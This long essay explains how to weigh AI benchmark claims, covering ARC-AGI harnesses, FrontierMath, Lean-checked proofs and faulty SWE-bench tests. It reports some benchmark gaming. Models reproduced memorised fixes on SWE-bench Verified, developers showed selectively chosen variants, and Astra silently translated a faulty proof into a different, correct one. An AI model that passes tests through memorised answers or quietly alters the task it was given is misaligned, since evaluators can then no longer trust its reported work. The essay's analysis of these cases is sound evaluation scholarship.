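The two famous scores come from different effort settings, 62.7% from maximum and 99.9% from high. At high effort in both harnesses, the gap is 45 points. Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The better runs also cost less. So "Astra scores 99.9%" is incomplete, because the score measures the model and harness together.

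People make bad comparisons when they ignore which harness produced a score. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the technology news site TNW, reports that many people, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement on the same harness is still enormous, but it is 55 points, not 92.

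OpenAI had complained about the official setup in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of a long game, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI also estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48% on these games. Comparing Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% would be another mistake, because Opus 5's score comes from the harder private games.

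A harness can also help a model by containing someone else's solution. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few public games. In one game it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another, the strategy did not carry over, and the model scored 0% with or without the harness. A high score obtained this way is weak evidence for the transfer claim, because the model did not have to discover the method itself.

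Chollet made about the same distinction when he responded to OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rejected harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use, as long as the tester reports them along with the cost. By this rule, the 99.9% is a legitimate score. The 62.7% is more useful for comparing models from different companies, because every model faces the same conditions. But the 99.9% is better evidence of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, since letting it keep its earlier thoughts doesn't give it a hint about the game.

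### What makes a change of criterion legitimate

Suppose a sceptic starts with odds of 1 to 9 on the transfer claim for the models of late 2024. Before the test, the sceptic gives a pass a probability of 0.5 if the transfer claim is true and 0.05 if the resemblance claim is true. (These numbers, and the others in this part, are illustrative.) The model passes. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds become 10 to 9 and the sceptic's credence rises from 10% to 53%.

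The sceptic now thinks that perhaps a model relying on resemblance could have passed fairly easily, and the 0.05 should have been 0.4. This lowers the ratio to 1.25 and the credence to 12%. Nothing else in the calculation has changed, so the dispute is only about whether the sceptic was justified in making that revision.

One way to judge a reason for discounting ARC-AGI after a model passes it is to ask whether the reason is independent of the result. The argument that a memorising model must have been able to pass, because this one passed, is not independent, since it assumes that this model was memorising. Evidence about the puzzles or the training data would be independent, because it would have been just as good if the model had failed.

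It also matters whether the sceptic stated the reason in advance, because someone who named a loophole beforehand can include it in the original calculation. Suppose the sceptic thought there was a 0.3 chance that the developer had trained on many similar puzzles, and that any model trained this way had a 0.8 chance of passing. The formula for a doubtful test then gives a pass a likelihood ratio of 0.59 / 0.275, or 2.1, and the credence rises to 19%.

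The same calculation raises the probability of the special training from 0.3 to 0.78, so the 19% already reflects the suspicion that a surprising pass arouses. A sceptic who also raises the 0.05 counts that suspicion twice. The loophole can also be investigated. The credence would rise to 53% if the developer turned out to have done no such training, and fall back to 10% if it had. A test of o3 without ARC training would therefore have been more informative than most of the argument about it.

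The third sign of good faith is that the person changed their credence when a model met the old criterion. Doubts about a test make that change smaller but do not eliminate it.

If a model that relies on resemblance passes 40% of the time, then failures are also weaker evidence for the resemblance claim. The likelihood ratio for a failure is 0.5 / 0.95, or 0.53, with the original numbers and 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83, with the revised ones. A sceptic who revises the number after a pass should also take back part of what they concluded from earlier failures on the same test, unless the training had changed in between. Writing the likelihoods down before the result, or fixing the terms of a public bet, makes this much harder to forget.

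### How ARC Prize's changes fare

The move from the first version of ARC-AGI to the second stands up well to the charge of moving the goalposts. Chollet had described the first version's flaws and promised a replacement six months before o3's result, and ARC Prize says work on the second version began in 2022. There was also evidence of the first version's weakness that didn't involve o3. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of simple grid operations until one fitted. According to ARC Prize, this kind of brute force could reach up to 50%. Chollet also changed his mind, crediting o3 with an ability he had said language models lacked.

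His explanation of o3 deserves some caution, because he had no access to its design and admitted that he was speculating about how it worked. He had argued that language models fetch stored solutions and cannot assemble new ones. He now wrote that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning for one that solves the puzzle, which makes it more than a plain language model. This fits his expectation in June that a winning system would combine language models with program search.

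The third version was also planned well in advance, not rushed out in response to a pass. ARC Prize announced in December 2024 that it was working on a test in a new format, and it ran a preview competition in the summer of 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report from January, gave early 2026 as the planned release date. When the report came out, the second version was still far from saturated.

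ARC Prize's statements since Astra are harder to judge. It clearly changed its opinion, and it admitted that one of its predictions had failed. Before the launch, it expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve, but Astra used fewer than the human baseline on 96% of the levels in the Provider Adapter harness. Yet the limits it now stresses, such as fixed goals and predictable rules, were in the games from the start. Its April paper said the official leaderboard was meant to help the public sense how close models were to human-level general intelligence. If near-perfect scores leave that question unanswered, the leaderboard was less suited to this purpose than the paper suggested.

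ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself, but it has not said how it would interpret the scores. Chollet's criterion, from the o3 announcement, is that AGI will have arrived once nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. To be usable, this criterion needs a time limit and a team size. For example, it could count as met if a team of ten tries for six months and fails to produce 50 such tasks.

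### The AI effect and Lakatos

AI researchers have complained about moving goalposts for decades. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed in *Machines Who Think* (1979) that each time somebody got a computer to do something clever, critics replied that it was not really thinking. This pattern is now called the AI effect. If critics always respond this way, no machine will ever count as intelligent, because intelligence will mean whatever machines cannot do yet.

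The defence against this charge is that a pass can reveal a weakness in the test, as happened with chess. Programs reached the top level by searching enormous numbers of positions. Critics who decided that chess was a poor test were right, and they had better grounds than the defeat of a human champion, because anyone could read how the programs worked and see that they could do nothing else.

That kind of evidence is harder to get for language models, because their workings are obscure and they can do many things. *PotARCin* (2026) proposes looking for it by testing whether a model that solves a puzzle from the first version of ARC can also use the same rule in closely related puzzles. If high-scoring models often could not, that would be a reason to distrust their scores that did not depend on disliking the result.

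In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), the philosopher Imre Lakatos accepted that scientists revise their theories after the fact to protect them from awkward results. He called such a revision progressive if it makes new predictions and some of them come true, and ad hoc if it only absorbs the awkward result.

Astronomy has an example of each. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet and calculated where to look, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that spot. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Both proposals came after a failed prediction, and only one led to a discovery. A late revision may therefore still be good if it makes a new prediction that could prove wrong.

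Some of the doubts about ARC scores lead to predictions that could prove false. Opus 5 was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and its sudden rise to 30.2% led to suspicions that Anthropic had trained it on similar games. If so, it should have improved less on games of another design. The Decoder reports a test of this on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor there than on ARC-AGI-3, and did worse than the predecessor when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This result fits the prediction, but it comes from one small private test and cannot show what data Anthropic used.

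A sceptic who attributes Astra's scores to pattern matching could take a similar risk by predicting that it will score low on private games that nobody had publicly described before its training ended.

### The same rules for enthusiasts

People who believe that models can reason also move the goalposts. Patel recalled showing an ARC puzzle to friends who were experienced machine-learning researchers. They said that of course a language model could solve it, gave ChatGPT a screenshot, and watched it fail. Their prediction was wrong, so their confidence should have dropped, but only a little, because a single puzzle is weak evidence and ChatGPT may simply have misread the screenshot.

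A believer who has a credence of 90% in the transfer claim and accepts the original chances of a pass (0.5 if the claim is true, 0.05 if it is false) should lower that credence to 83% after a failure. If the believer decides afterwards that the test was unfair, and that even a model with general methods had only a 0.1 chance of passing, the credence stays at about 90%. But a later pass on the same test then has a likelihood ratio of 2 (0.1 / 0.05) instead of 10. Anyone who dismissed the scores below 1% in March as a quirk of unusual games has to explain what changed before citing 99.9% in September as proof of general intelligence.

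OpenAI complained about the harness only after a low score, so the complaint fails the requirement of advance notice, but it otherwise does well. OpenAI already used the settings in its own products, and its explanation predicted that scores would rise once the model could remember its reasoning, which they did. ARC Prize later confirmed a large effect with Astra. The complaint would have been less convincing if OpenAI had only called the test unrealistic and stopped reporting scores on it. The same questions apply when a company abandons a benchmark altogether, as OpenAI did with the coding test SWE-bench Verified.

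Definitions of AGI can also change. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, warns that those based on performance can be so loose that existing systems already meet them. It raises the opposite concern about Chollet's approach, which may be so closely tied to one kind of puzzle that it measures a talent for those puzzles. An enthusiast who used to require human-like learning of new skills, and now requires only good performance on a list of office tasks, has made AGI easier to reach without any change in the models. The new definition may suit an economist, but a credence that "AGI has arrived" under it is a credence in a different claim and is little guide to whether the old one is true.

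## FrontierMath, developer-reported results and corrected data

ARC Prize tested o3 and Astra itself, so readers did not have to rely on OpenAI for the scores. But on many benchmarks, the first score comes from the company that built the model. FrontierMath is a useful case because OpenAI had also paid for the test, which later turned out to contain many errors.

### A record score from the sponsor

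Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a collection of original, unpublished mathematics problems. The first three tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and a fourth tier, added in 2025, contains research-level mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* mentions interviews with three Fields Medalists and an olympiad expert, who expected AI to take several years to solve the hardest problems.

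In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. Most readers did not know at the time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to "much but not all" of its data, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* explains.

Epoch AI wrote in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's funding, and received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing the problems by email, according to a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch had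 a separate set OpenAI had not seen.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a developer with access to the problems can benefit without training on them, for example by choosing the model version or prompt that scores highest.

In April 2025, Epoch tested the public release of OpenAI's o3, which scored about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more computing power, or different problems. OpenAI's result seems to have come from an early set of 180 problems, and Epoch's from a set of 290. The released o3 was also a different model from the one OpenAI had previewed.

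The gap is about four standard errors, so luck is a poor explanation. If the larger problem set contained the smaller one, the change of problems cannot explain the whole gap either, because a model that solved 25.2% of the original 180 problems and none of the 110 new ones would still have scored 15.6%. OpenAI most likely measured a different model under more generous conditions. Most people remembered only the 25%, although OpenAI's Mark Chen had said at the announcement that the score required "aggressive test-time compute settings".

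### Jeffrey's rule

Bayes's rule, as used so far, treats the test result as certain, but someone who reads a company's announcement is certain only that the company reported it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dealt with uncertain evidence in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his best-known example, a person looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and becomes more confident, but not certain, that it is green.

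Let E be the statement that a reported score holds under independent conditions, meaning that an outside tester would get about the same score with the model the public can use. Let q be the reader's credence in E after the report. Jeffrey's rule is:

new credence = (credence given E) × q + (credence given not E) × (1 − q)

Suppose a reader would have a credence of 0.6 in the transfer claim if the score held, and 0.3 if it did not. If the reader is 40% confident that the score holds, the new credence in the claim is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.42. These inputs are illustrative, like all the credences and likelihoods below.

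The rule works only if the report affects the transfer claim solely through E. If the reader also learns from the announcement that the model made thousands of attempts at each problem, that fact is direct evidence about how the model reasons, and the reader has to change the 0.6 as well.

### How a source's interest enters

A reader can calculate the 40% from the chance of a favourable report if the score would hold and the chance of such a report if it would not, and should not base it on a guess about the company's honesty. A source's interest in the result mainly raises the second chance. A company can raise it without lying, by choosing the settings, the problems and when to publish.

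Suppose the reader starts with credence 0.25 that a score like this would hold. Their prior credence in the transfer claim is then 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75, or about 0.38. The table compares three things the reader might learn.

| What the reader learns | Chance if the score would hold | Chance if it would not | Credence that it holds | Credence in transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disinterested tester reports the score | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
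| The developer reports the score | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| The developer ran the test but reports nothing | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.32 |

The developer's report still raises the credence in transfer, but only from 0.38 to 0.42. If the developer reported no score, the credence would fall, because a developer with a good score would probably have published it. For the same reason, readers can usually trust a company's bad news about its own model more than its good news.

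Epoch's test in April 2025 was direct evidence about E. If it left the reader with a credence of 0.05 that the 25.2% score would hold for the released model, the reader's credence in transfer fell to about 0.32. That is lower than before the announcement, when the reader gave such a score a one-in-four chance of holding.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

A company can also mislead readers with a true score through its choice of what to report. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on LMArena, a website that computes chess-style ratings from people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The rating of 1417 belonged to an "experimental chat version", which Meta's announcement mentioned. When the downloadable version later joined the leaderboard, it ranked 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised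 to appeal to human voters.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) then reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the release. Publishing the best score from many variants inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. With 27 equally good variants, the highest score will, on average, exceed their true rating by about two standard errors.

Selection also lowers the likelihood ratio. Suppose a variant reaches an impressive rating with probability 0.5 if the developer's models are strong and 0.05 if they are not. For a single variant, the ratio is 10. With 27 independent variants, at least one will almost certainly reach the rating if the models are strong, but the chance is still 1 − 0.95²⁷, or 0.75, if they are not. The ratio falls to 1.3. Real variants resemble each other, so the ratio would fall less, but a reader who doesn't know the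 number of attempts cannot calculate how much.

LMArena measures which answers people prefer, which may have little to do with reasoning. But the same calculation applies to a mathematics score if the developer chose among several models, prompts or sets of problems.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked them, Epoch released a corrected set on 12 June. It corrected 123 problems in the first three tiers and 12 in Tier 4, and removed 5 from the first three tiers and 7 from Tier 4. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. The corrected benchmark has 295 problems in the first three tiers and 43 in Tier 4.

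The corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reprints Epoch's posts. People who used FrontierMath to compare models therefore had less to revise than those who used it to judge how much mathematics models could do.

As the formula for a doubtful test showed, broken problems mainly weaken the evidence from failures, so the low scores on the old set lose more of their value as evidence than OpenAI's 25.2% does. Broken problems could also help detect leaks, because a model that often gave the old key's wrong answers when other strong models did not would probably have seen the key.

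In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The best score had been about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025.

OpenAI's access to problems still justifies some doubt about its own models. But Anthropic did not sponsor the benchmark, and *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 88% on the corrected tier in June. Privileged access therefore cannot be the main reason models now do well on these problems.

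### How to undo an update

When somebody corrects a benchmark, people who learned from the old scores should revise their beliefs, but this is harder than it sounds. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, and told them at random that they had done well or badly. The experimenters then admitted that they had made up the scores. People who had received good scores still rated their ability higher than those who had received bad ones.

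A person who remembers only a general impression cannot remove one piece of evidence from it. Writing down the prior odds and the likelihood ratio of each result solves this problem, because the person can then replace any ratio that turns out to be wrong and multiply again. The record below is for a reader with prior odds of 1 to 3 on the transfer claim, and it assumes that the results are independent under each claim.

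| Evidence | Ratio at first | Ratio after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A developer reports a high score, and an outsider later gets a lower one | 2 | 1.2 |
| The model keeps its score on fresh problems | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The model fails a different test, which later proves to have broken problems | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Credence in the transfer claim** | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The two corrections nearly cancel. A reader who made only the first would end at 0.23, and one who made only the second at 0.44. Sceptics are more likely to hear about inflated scores and believers about broken problems, so each side can end up further from 0.32 by making a justified correction.

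Recording ratios is better than recording levels of trust. If someone sets q at 0.4 after one article and at 0.7 after another, the final value depends on which article they read last. The philosopher Hartry Field showed in *A Note on Jeffrey Conditionalization* (1978) that recording how strongly each experience should shift the odds avoids this problem, because multiplication gives the same result in any order.

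### Proofs that a computer can check

Readers of a score have to trust whoever ran the test, but anyone with the necessary skill can check a proof. Software can do part of the checking. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, rejects a proof if any step does not follow from the previous ones.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's proof, it can, for a fluid that starts at rest while a smooth external force acts on it. Two of the official problem's four versions allow such a force.

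An unreleased model, which OpenAI ran as about 10,000 simultaneous agents, produced the proof in about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems.

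OpenAI's interest in success matters much less for the truth of these theorems than it did for the o3 score, because a valid proof remains valid no matter how many other attempts failed. But the failures do matter when using the proofs to judge the model. If a weak method solves one problem in a thousand by luck, 4,000 attempts will produce about four successes on average, with a 98% chance of at least one. Luck could therefore easily explain a single published proof, but it would be a very poor explanation for hundreds of correct ones.

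OpenAI deserves credit for stating the number of problems. When it published ten results in August, Willison (2026) noted that it had not said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. But International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only what it judged significant, so dividing 372 by 4,000 does not give a success rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also release the problems its model failed to solve.

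### What a check in Lean leaves open

Lean checks that the code proves the statement written in it. Someone still has to check that this statement is the problem mathematicians care about, and that the code contains no extra axioms or placeholders for missing steps.

A successful check also does not show that an accompanying proof in ordinary language is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is true, and Astra returned a Lean proof that used the correct factorisation. Lean accepted this proof, which did not contain the original's error.

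Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. At one point, the paper's stated bound on a function's derivatives uses four additional derivatives of another function, while the Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the two versions prove different bounds by different arguments. The researchers do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs.

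Lean also doesn't check whether an idea is new. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that one of the ten August proofs, about how tightly balls can fit together, presented as new a crucial argument that had appeared in a 2016 paper. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas in its work on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI denied this, saying that nobody had looked at specific user data to solve the problem, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the two men's use of its products had helped to improve its models.

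For the dispute about reasoning, novelty matters as much as correctness. Suppose that, if the decisive ideas were absent from the training data, a correct proof of a given open problem has a probability of 0.3 under the transfer claim and 0.01 under the resemblance claim. The likelihood ratio is then 30. Now suppose there is a 0.4 chance that the ideas were present, in which case a model relying on resemblance would succeed with probability 0.15. The probability under the resemblance claim rises to 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.066. If the probability under the transfer claim stays at 0.3, the ratio falls to about 4.5. A specialist who traced where the ideas came from could change this ratio far more than another check of the proof in Lean.

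OpenAI's staff helped with the Navier–Stokes proof by moving agents to the most promising problem and using the company's programming tool, Codex, to pass useful ideas between groups. The proof is therefore evidence about a large, guided system, and a single copy of the model might do much worse.

### Verification as of late November 2026

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He considered seven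 relevant, and only one had a Lean check.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version by 29 November. Sutherland expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. If each family has one main result, about 156 main results have a Lean version and 216 do not. Suppose that 2% of the results with a Lean version fail because the formal statement is wrong, and that 15% of the others fail. The expected number of failures is then about 3 in the first group and 32 in the second. Errors can also spread from one manuscript to others that depend on it, so the actual number could be far from this average.

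Mathematicians believe the Navier–Stokes proof is technically correct but have struggled to learn anything from its 166 pages, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

OpenAI handled a later claim differently. In October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. This is half of another Clay problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked whether the Lean statement matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They published the Lean code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they do not claim to understand fully. Readers therefore have better evidence that the theorem is true than that the written proof is sound.

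On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The same day, he and Buckmaster published their own Navier–Stokes proof, which needs no external force. Reports on the Riemann proof conflict. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported on 22 November that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified it. Three days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the two teams had said they had confirmed that either formal statement matched the real problem. The articles may refer to different checks, since running the code is much quicker than checking that the formal statement is right. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was 98% or 99% confident in the Riemann proof. The new Navier–Stokes proof also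 depends on a numerical certificate that Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet released.

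## SWE-bench and the discovery of faulty test items

Computers can check programs as well as proofs. They usually check a program by running tests, short pieces of code that use the program and compare what it does with what it should do. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and they can require behavior that a correct program doesn't need. Both weaknesses affect SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of language models' ability to repair software.

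SWE-bench, released in 2023, is built from real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task gives the model an issue, such as a bug report, that a programmer has already resolved, along with the code from before the repair. The model has to write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests then grade the patch. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others already pass on the old code and are rerun to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

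Programmers wrote these tests to check one particular repair, so the tests may reject a different repair that works equally well. In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove tasks with this problem. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers assigned to each, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon began to routinely report their scores on it when announcing new models.

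### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found that 82 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

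In 49 of the 82, the tests required some detail of the original repair. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In 26 others, the tests checked for behaviour that the task did not describe. For example, one repair to a mathematics library had resolved three issues at once, but the task described only one of them. The remaining seven had other faults.

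OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a model often failed them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly called at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks flawed. Estimating the overall rate would take a representative sample, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out. The audit does give a minimum of 16.4% (82 flawed tasks out of 500), well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. A model that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6%, so much of the gap between the best score and 100% may have been due to flawed tasks.

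OpenAI also found signs of contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task did not explicitly ask for, but GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that the parameter was added in about version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models for memorized content, with up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. These examples establish that answers had leaked, but OpenAI did not publish a rate, so we can't tell how much the leaks raised scores.

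### Tests that accept wrong patches

An audit that starts from failures is unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, because models pass those. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for lenient tests by rechecking patches from the top 30 systems that had passed. They wrote tests for code that the old tests did not reach, and generated plausible but wrong patches to see which would pass. This strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed, and the leading system's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

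The strict tests could therefore lower a perfect model's score by 16.4 points, and lenient tests apparently raised a real model's score by 16.6. Someone who read only OpenAI's audit would conclude that scores on SWE-bench Verified were too low, and someone who read only the work of Yu and colleagues would conclude the opposite.

The stronger tests can also be faulty. Before the main evaluation, Yu and colleagues found that in 53 tasks their new tests depended on details of the original repair, and they had to revise or remove them. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises an earlier study which found that only 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. It also describes a study of 251 patches for the original SWE-bench, in which the issue text contained the complete solution in about a third of cases. That fault also raises scores, even if no solutions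 have leaked into the training data.

### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had built to be harder and clearer. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* explains that experts added a problem statement and a list of requirements to each task, and that the original fixes changed an average of 107.4 lines of code. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

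OpenAI audited this benchmark too, and in July it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 faulty tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review, in which five software engineers examined each flagged task, identified 249 as faulty (34.1%). OpenAI summarized the result as about 30%. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the true number could be higher.

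Some tests were too strict, and some instructions were vague or misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task where the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two. Other tests were too lenient, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in only 4.1%.

Scale AI then reviewed its own benchmark with Reflection AI, another AI company. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. The table shows what was wrong with those 480, counting each task once.

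| Fault | Usual effect on scores | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never state | Lowers | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Lowers | 10 | 5 |
| Grading software or setup is defective | Lowers | 228 | 19 |
| Instructions give away the solution | Raises | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change | Raises | 1 | 33 |
| Other | Unclear | 15 | 6 |

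Many of the repairs were small, and 223 tasks needed changes only to their grading files, so 480 is not a count of tasks that gave wrong results. Of the 89 tasks the team removed, 46 had faults that lower scores and 37 had faults that raise them. Another audit, for *SWEPatchTest* (2026), kept 461 tasks as good enough for its purposes and excluded 270. These counts differ mainly because the auditors set different standards.

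### Why the direction of the error depends on the score

Overly strict tests lower a model's score by rejecting correct patches, while overly lenient tests raise it by accepting wrong ones. A benchmark with both faults can therefore underrate a strong model and overrate a weak one.

Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark, estimated both error rates for SWE-Bench Pro from 30 random tasks, using a language model as judge. VentureBeat reported that the tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. If a model writes a correct patch for a share t of the tasks, its expected score is:

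0.76t + 0.085(1 − t)

A model that is right 10% of the time would score about 15%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score about 69%. The two errors cancel out when a model is right about 26% of the time. On these figures, the score of 23.3% was slightly too high, and later scores were too low by growing amounts.

But even a perfect model could score only 76%, so the formula cannot explain a score of 80.3%. The 24% is an estimate from 30 tasks with a standard error of about 8 points, so chance could account for the difference. Alternatively, the model may have memorized the original repairs, which pass even the strictest tests.

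### Bounds on the score for sound items

Even without error rates, arithmetic limits what a model's score on the sound items can be. Let x be its overall score and e the share of faulty items. The lowest possible score on the sound items comes from assuming that the model passed every faulty one:

(x − e) / (1 − e)

If a model scores x overall and a share e of the items is faulty, its highest possible score on the valid items is x / (1 − e), capped at 100%, which assumes that it failed every faulty item. With x = 80.3% and e = 30%, its score on the valid items is between 72% (50.3 / 70) and 100%.

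By the same numbers, the model must have passed some faulty items. Sound items can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10.3 of the 80.3 points came from the faulty 30%. The model therefore passed at least 34% of the faulty items, or about 75 tasks.

Lenient tests cannot account for all of these passes. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes. By the engineers' count, 482 tasks were not judged faulty, and the main fault in about 69 others was lenient tests. Even if the model passed all of those, it must also have passed about 36 tasks with a different main fault, usually one that should have made a correct patch fail.

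Several other things could explain such passes, and each has a check that would help to separate it from the rest.

| Possible explanation | Check | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient tests | Experts or stronger tests examine the patches that passed | Many patches are wrong |
| The model remembers the repair | Rename things throughout the project, in both code and tests | The passes become rarer |
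| The model looked up the repair during the test | Block the internet and the project's later history | The passes become rarer |
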